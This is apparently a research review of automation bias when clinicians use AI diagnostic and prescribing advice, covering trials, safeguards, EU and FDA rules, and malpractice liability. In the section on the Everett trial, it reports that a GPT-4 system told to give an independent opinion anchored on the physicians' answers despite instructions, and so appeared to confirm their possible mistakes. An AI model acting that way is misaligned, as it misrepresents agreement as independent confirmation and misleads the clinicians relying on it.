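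A later experiment with the same labels, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice, so it can't show whether errors mislead more when they come from an AI. Physicians in that experiment rated advice more highly when it had the AI label, the opposite of the radiologists' preference in 2021. Attitudes to AI may have changed since Gaube's first experiment, or they may depend on how the advice looks. The most direct test of the objection would be to repeat Gaube's first experiment with wrong advice from a current language model.

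Even if human and machine mistakes do equal damage, doctors encounter them in different circumstances. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can present its answer first. It can also do so for every patient. The objection also applies less well to omission errors. The mammography readers who missed more cancers with the AI tool had received no false statement about those tumours. They might have taken the absence of a mark to mean that the area was healthy, but that inference makes sense only if the system is supposed to check everything.

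Following the advice may not have been a bias at all. The registration of Qazi's trial, *Trust or Verify?*, defines automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions". A lower score after wrong advice shows that physicians relied on it, but not that they relied on it too much. Someone who gives sensible weight to a usually reliable source will still make mistakes when that source is wrong. It would be evidence of over-reliance if physicians skipped checks they would otherwise have made, as participants in the Australian prescribing experiment seem to have done, judging by its logs, or if they accepted bad advice as readily as good. Qazi's published scores don't show whether physicians did either.

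### Errors that nobody planted

In experiments with planted errors, the errors tend to be far more common than in ordinary use, and the participants have no real patient in front of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in real clinics. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it sent the specialist a report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The other patients' reports gave only age and sex. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on a chatbot report, and consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own.

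Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were copying the chatbot by checking if a classifier could tell the notes of patients who had used it from those of patients who had not. The classifier did little better than chance (F1 score = 0.57, P = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

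This is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the notes wholesale, but it is a weak test for automation bias. A specialist who accepts a wrong diagnosis of gastritis writes a note that looks like any other note about gastritis. If this happened to one patient in 20, the notes as a whole would hardly change. Finding such cases would require checking each diagnosis independently. The specialists also seem to have paid attention to the suggestions. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 picked its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

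Tao and colleagues also compared the chatbot's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 67% of cases and the test orders in 71%. They disagreed outright in only 3% to 6% of cases, and the remaining notes were blank. High agreement could mean that the specialists copied the chatbot, that both were right, or that both made the same mistake. One way to separate these explanations is to run the AI for every patient and hide its output from half of the doctors.

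*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant listened to every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but in 120 randomly chosen consultations the physician could not see the suggestions. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

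Physicians who saw the suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time, compared with 62% for those who did not (adjusted figures). Physicians in the comparison condition were not allowed to look anything up, so the gain over normal practice would probably be smaller. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. Without the hidden condition, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance, but most were probably mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37), so the study can't rule out that seeing the wrong suggestion made no difference.

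A physician who matched the AI's mistake might have made a different mistake without it, so a match doesn't necessarily mean the AI did harm. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the harm. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 79 of the 140 consultations with visible suggestions, and 73 of these matched a right suggestion, which leaves 6 right diagnoses when the suggestion was wrong. The same subtraction for hidden suggestions leaves 14.

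| First diagnosis right | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| When the AI was wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

This assumes that physicians were right whenever they matched a right suggestion and wrong whenever they failed to match one. On that assumption, right suggestions raised accuracy by about 18 points and wrong ones lowered it by about as much. The assistant would then help on balance if it was right more than half the time, and it was right in 62% of the consultations. Goddard's prescribing experiment gave almost the same break-even point. Because the counts of 6 and 14 are small, the harm could be much larger or smaller than 18 points.

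The assistant based its suggestions on the conversation, so a physician who pursued a wrong diagnosis could lead the assistant to the same one. This may explain some of the 40% agreement when the suggestions were hidden. When they were visible, the physician and the assistant could influence each other, and the assistant may have been wrong in different cases than when they were hidden.

Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped most in the hardest cases and slightly reduced accuracy in the easiest quarter. They measured difficulty by how often unaided physicians in the same study got a case wrong, but each case had only three unaided attempts on average. A case that physicians happened to get right all three times would count as easy and leave the assisted group little chance to do better. This exaggerates both the benefit in hard cases and the harm in easy ones.

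## Safeguards and what they cost

An ideal safeguard would make clinicians reject wrong advice without changing how they respond to correct advice. Real safeguards can change both responses, and few experiments have measured both.

### Display, training and accountability

The cheapest safeguards change how the software presents its advice. In a study by Berner and colleagues, residents were more likely to accept wrong diagnoses when the software displayed them prominently. Making advice less prominent should therefore reduce commission errors, though clinicians would probably overlook more correct advice too. Another paper in Goddard's 2012 review found that too much on-screen detail increased bias, so remedies that add information may make it worse.

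Software can also offer information instead of commands. For example, it might report that a patient's kidney function has fallen rather than tell the doctor to halve the dose. A command removes a step of reasoning, which people short of time may be glad to skip. A 2001 study of pilots suggested that imperfect software did less damage when it described the situation than when it told them what to do. But a user who is given only information has to work out the response, and may get it wrong.

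A third option is to show the software's confidence in each case. In a 2006 experiment, also with pilots, people relied on a system more appropriately when it updated its confidence figure with each piece of advice than when it gave one overall figure. This can only work if the figure is lower when the software is wrong. It also does little to prevent omission errors. In the 2026 mammography study, the cancers that the tool missed had no score that could have alerted anyone.

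The review's evidence on training is mixed. Some studies suggested that training helps people recognise a system's errors, particularly the kind that lead to commission errors, while a 2001 study implied that training had no effect on automation bias. Training reduced complacency more clearly. Automation bias still occurred in later experiments, although the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a course on AI and the Australian students had been told to check every alert. But neither experiment had a comparison group without the training or instruction, so both measures may have helped somewhat.

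Results on accountability also conflict. In two studies, making people accountable for their decisions increased their vigilance. In a third, it had no effect, but participants who felt accountable made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case telling others they are responsible would achieve little. Goddard nevertheless concluded that training and accountability improve appropriate reliance, which is more than these results can support.

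### Explanations

If clinicians could see why a program reached its answer, they might notice when its reasons were bad. For medical images, an explanation usually means shading the parts of the picture that most influenced the program. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such shading protects clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

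The experiment used nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two vignettes without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions.

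| AI predictions | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If a hospital's AI behaved like the standard model for 80% of patients and like the biased one for the other 20%, it would barely improve accuracy overall.

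Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, though, since a gain of 7.2 points would have removed more than half of the harm. A likely reason for the small gain is that shading shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not whether it interpreted them correctly, so a false diagnosis of pneumonia looks plausible when the shading falls on the lungs.

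These models date from 2022 and 2023, but later research on image explanations has not produced much better results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with an explanation added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation. The second gain was not significant and could have come from looking at the scan a third time. These averages also don't show whether explanations helped when the AI was wrong.

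Another of the eight studies tested explanations that show how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer. It found that these explanations increased users' understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. More trust is also a doubtful benefit, because an explanation that makes people trust a program in general will also make its mistakes more persuasive.

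### Who gives the first opinion

Clinicians who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have something to compare it with, which should make them less likely to adopt the AI's answer without thinking. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), seventy US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system with the vignette, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

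Physicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it after answering on their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score without AI was 75%, but that figure comes from the second group's initial answers, so some of this group's improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

The trial measured overall accuracy, not resistance to wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% on these vignettes on its own. After physicians saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (8%) and rose in 52. Those 12 cases are the closest available count of negative consultations. The group that saw the AI's opinion first has no such count because those physicians gave no earlier answer, so the trial can't show which order made mistakes more harmful.

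Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This difference alone is not enough reason to let the AI go first, because people who are more influenced by advice will score higher when it is mostly good but would score lower when it is bad.

The trial also exposed a weakness in using the AI as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, but only 3% when it went first. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI was anchoring on the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. The AI might therefore have repeated a physician's mistake and appeared to confirm it. A simple remedy would be to have the AI finish its own assessment before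 it receives the physician's.

### The cost of rejecting right advice

Suppose clinicians always follow a tool's advice until a safeguard makes them reject 60% of its wrong advice and 5% of its right advice. Assume each rejection turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. For 10,000 patients, the results depend on the tool's accuracy as follows.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Accuracy with the safeguard |
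|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,200 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 88% |
| 95% | 300 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 93.25% |

The same safeguard raises accuracy by 8 points with the weaker tool and lowers it by 1.75 points with the better one. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject and *f* the share of right advice that they reject, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pf*

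With these figures, the safeguard stops being useful once the tool is right more than about 92% of the time. The example overstates the safeguard's benefit because it assumes that a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis always finds the right one. If doctors found it only half the time, the limit would fall to about 86%.

Counting errors equally is also a simplification. If the tool's rare mistakes would kill patients and the right advice that clinicians reject concerns minor matters, a safeguard may be worth having even though it lowers accuracy. The most important thing is that the safeguard helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong. A general warning to be sceptical may just make them reject more of both. The British general practitioners in Goddard's experiment accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, so making them more sceptical of all advice would have led them to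 reject nearly as much right advice as wrong.

There is some evidence that doctors already reject too much AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This second error can lead to over-reliance, because it makes agreement with the AI more reassuring than it should be. The same person can therefore give the AI too little weight when it disagrees with them and too much when it agrees.

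Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, a guide to AI in clinical reasoning and decision making, warns about clinicians who accept AI output uncritically because it matches their intuition, and others who reject it without due consideration because it does not. The second habit is harmful because an AI can improve a diagnosis only when it disagrees with the doctor.

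Under-reliance does more harm as AI improves. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians and the AI worked separately, so the study doesn't show how often physicians would reject its advice. But if they were right in no more than 36% of the cases where they overrode it, most of their overrides would end in a wrong diagnosis. The gap could be much smaller in practice, because simulated cases leave out much of a real consultation and a generalist would normally refer very hard cases to a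 specialist.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. Most diagnostic software should fall in the later group because it counts as a medical device, while emergency triage software is on the Act's stand-alone list. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European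 Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

The amendment left the oversight duties unchanged. Their weakness is that users who know the software can be wrong may still rely on it too much. The Australian students knew that the alerts could be wrong, yet they seldom looked up a dangerous drug that the software had failed to flag. Article 14 also doesn't limit how often users may follow wrong advice or mention under-reliance.

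In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which decision support software to regulate as a medical device. Its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software for health professionals escapes device regulation if it meets four criteria set by law:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram tracing.
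- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA addresses automation bias under the fourth criterion, treating it as over-reliance that can lead to both commission and omission errors. To allow independent review, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. The FDA warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant details first. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways.

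One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram by analysing the radiologist's report and the patient's records. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, it fails the fourth criterion and is therefore a device. Doctors can't see which information it used or which factors most influenced its recommendation, and they know too little about the training data to judge whether the results apply to their patients.

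The criterion concerns what doctors are able to review, and the prescribing experiment shows that they can actually review much less. A developer could follow all of the FDA's recommendations without testing whether users catch the software's mistakes, although the FDA says that some developers may need to do usability testing.

The FDA also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because users lack time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence behind it is thin. The FDA cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper, and Goddard's review and Rosbach's experiment offer only modest support. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third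 criterion, and time pressure now counts mainly under the fourth.

Another provision is hard to reconcile with the advice to offer information instead of commands. Software that gives a single, specific recommendation normally fails the third criterion, while software that gives a ranked list of options passes. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The software may be wrong that only one option is appropriate.

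The mammography, pathology and electrocardiogram programs in the experiments described earlier would fail the first criterion and count as devices, however well their output was explained. The fourth criterion matters more for programs that work from text, including language models. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after they reach the market.

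### Malpractice and the pressure to agree

Courts may influence how doctors treat AI advice as much as regulators do. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had published the underlying study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

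Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. In the second case, a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

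The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, but the rise to 73% is too large for that. The rise is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning had a better opportunity to avoid the mistake. The size of that advantage depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Dismissing a warning is not very careless if nearly all of them are false, but a jury sees only the correct warning that the radiologist dismissed.

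A radiologist who thinks a warning is false can dismiss it or order another test. Dismissing it risks a lawsuit in which the AI's warning is evidence against them. Ordering the test protects the radiologist but causes the patient anxiety, and someone else usually pays for it. Bernstein told Axios that he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. Liability could therefore encourage commission errors even among doctors who have weighed the evidence and reached the right conclusion. These doctors would be following the advice without believing it, which is not automation bias in the usual sense, but researchers could not distinguish the two in an experiment that counts only final decisions.

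The study did not test this directly. Its participants were lay people, not radiologists, and it included no case in which a doctor harmed a patient by following a false alarm. If juries punished that mistake just as severely, the pressure to agree would be weaker.

Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third after participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is always right until they see its error rate. Alternatively, a low error rate may have made it seem reasonable to trust an all-clear, in which case the information would protect radiologists who made omission errors along with the AI.

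Having radiologists read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may also reduce their legal risk. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, compared a radiologist who did this with one who read the scan only once, with the AI's result. Both reached the same wrong conclusion. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read twice. Reading twice takes more time, however, and its legal benefit doesn't depend on whether it catches more mistakes.

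In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on its wording, such a law could increase the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, because they could blame the product if they followed wrong advice but not if they overrode correct advice.
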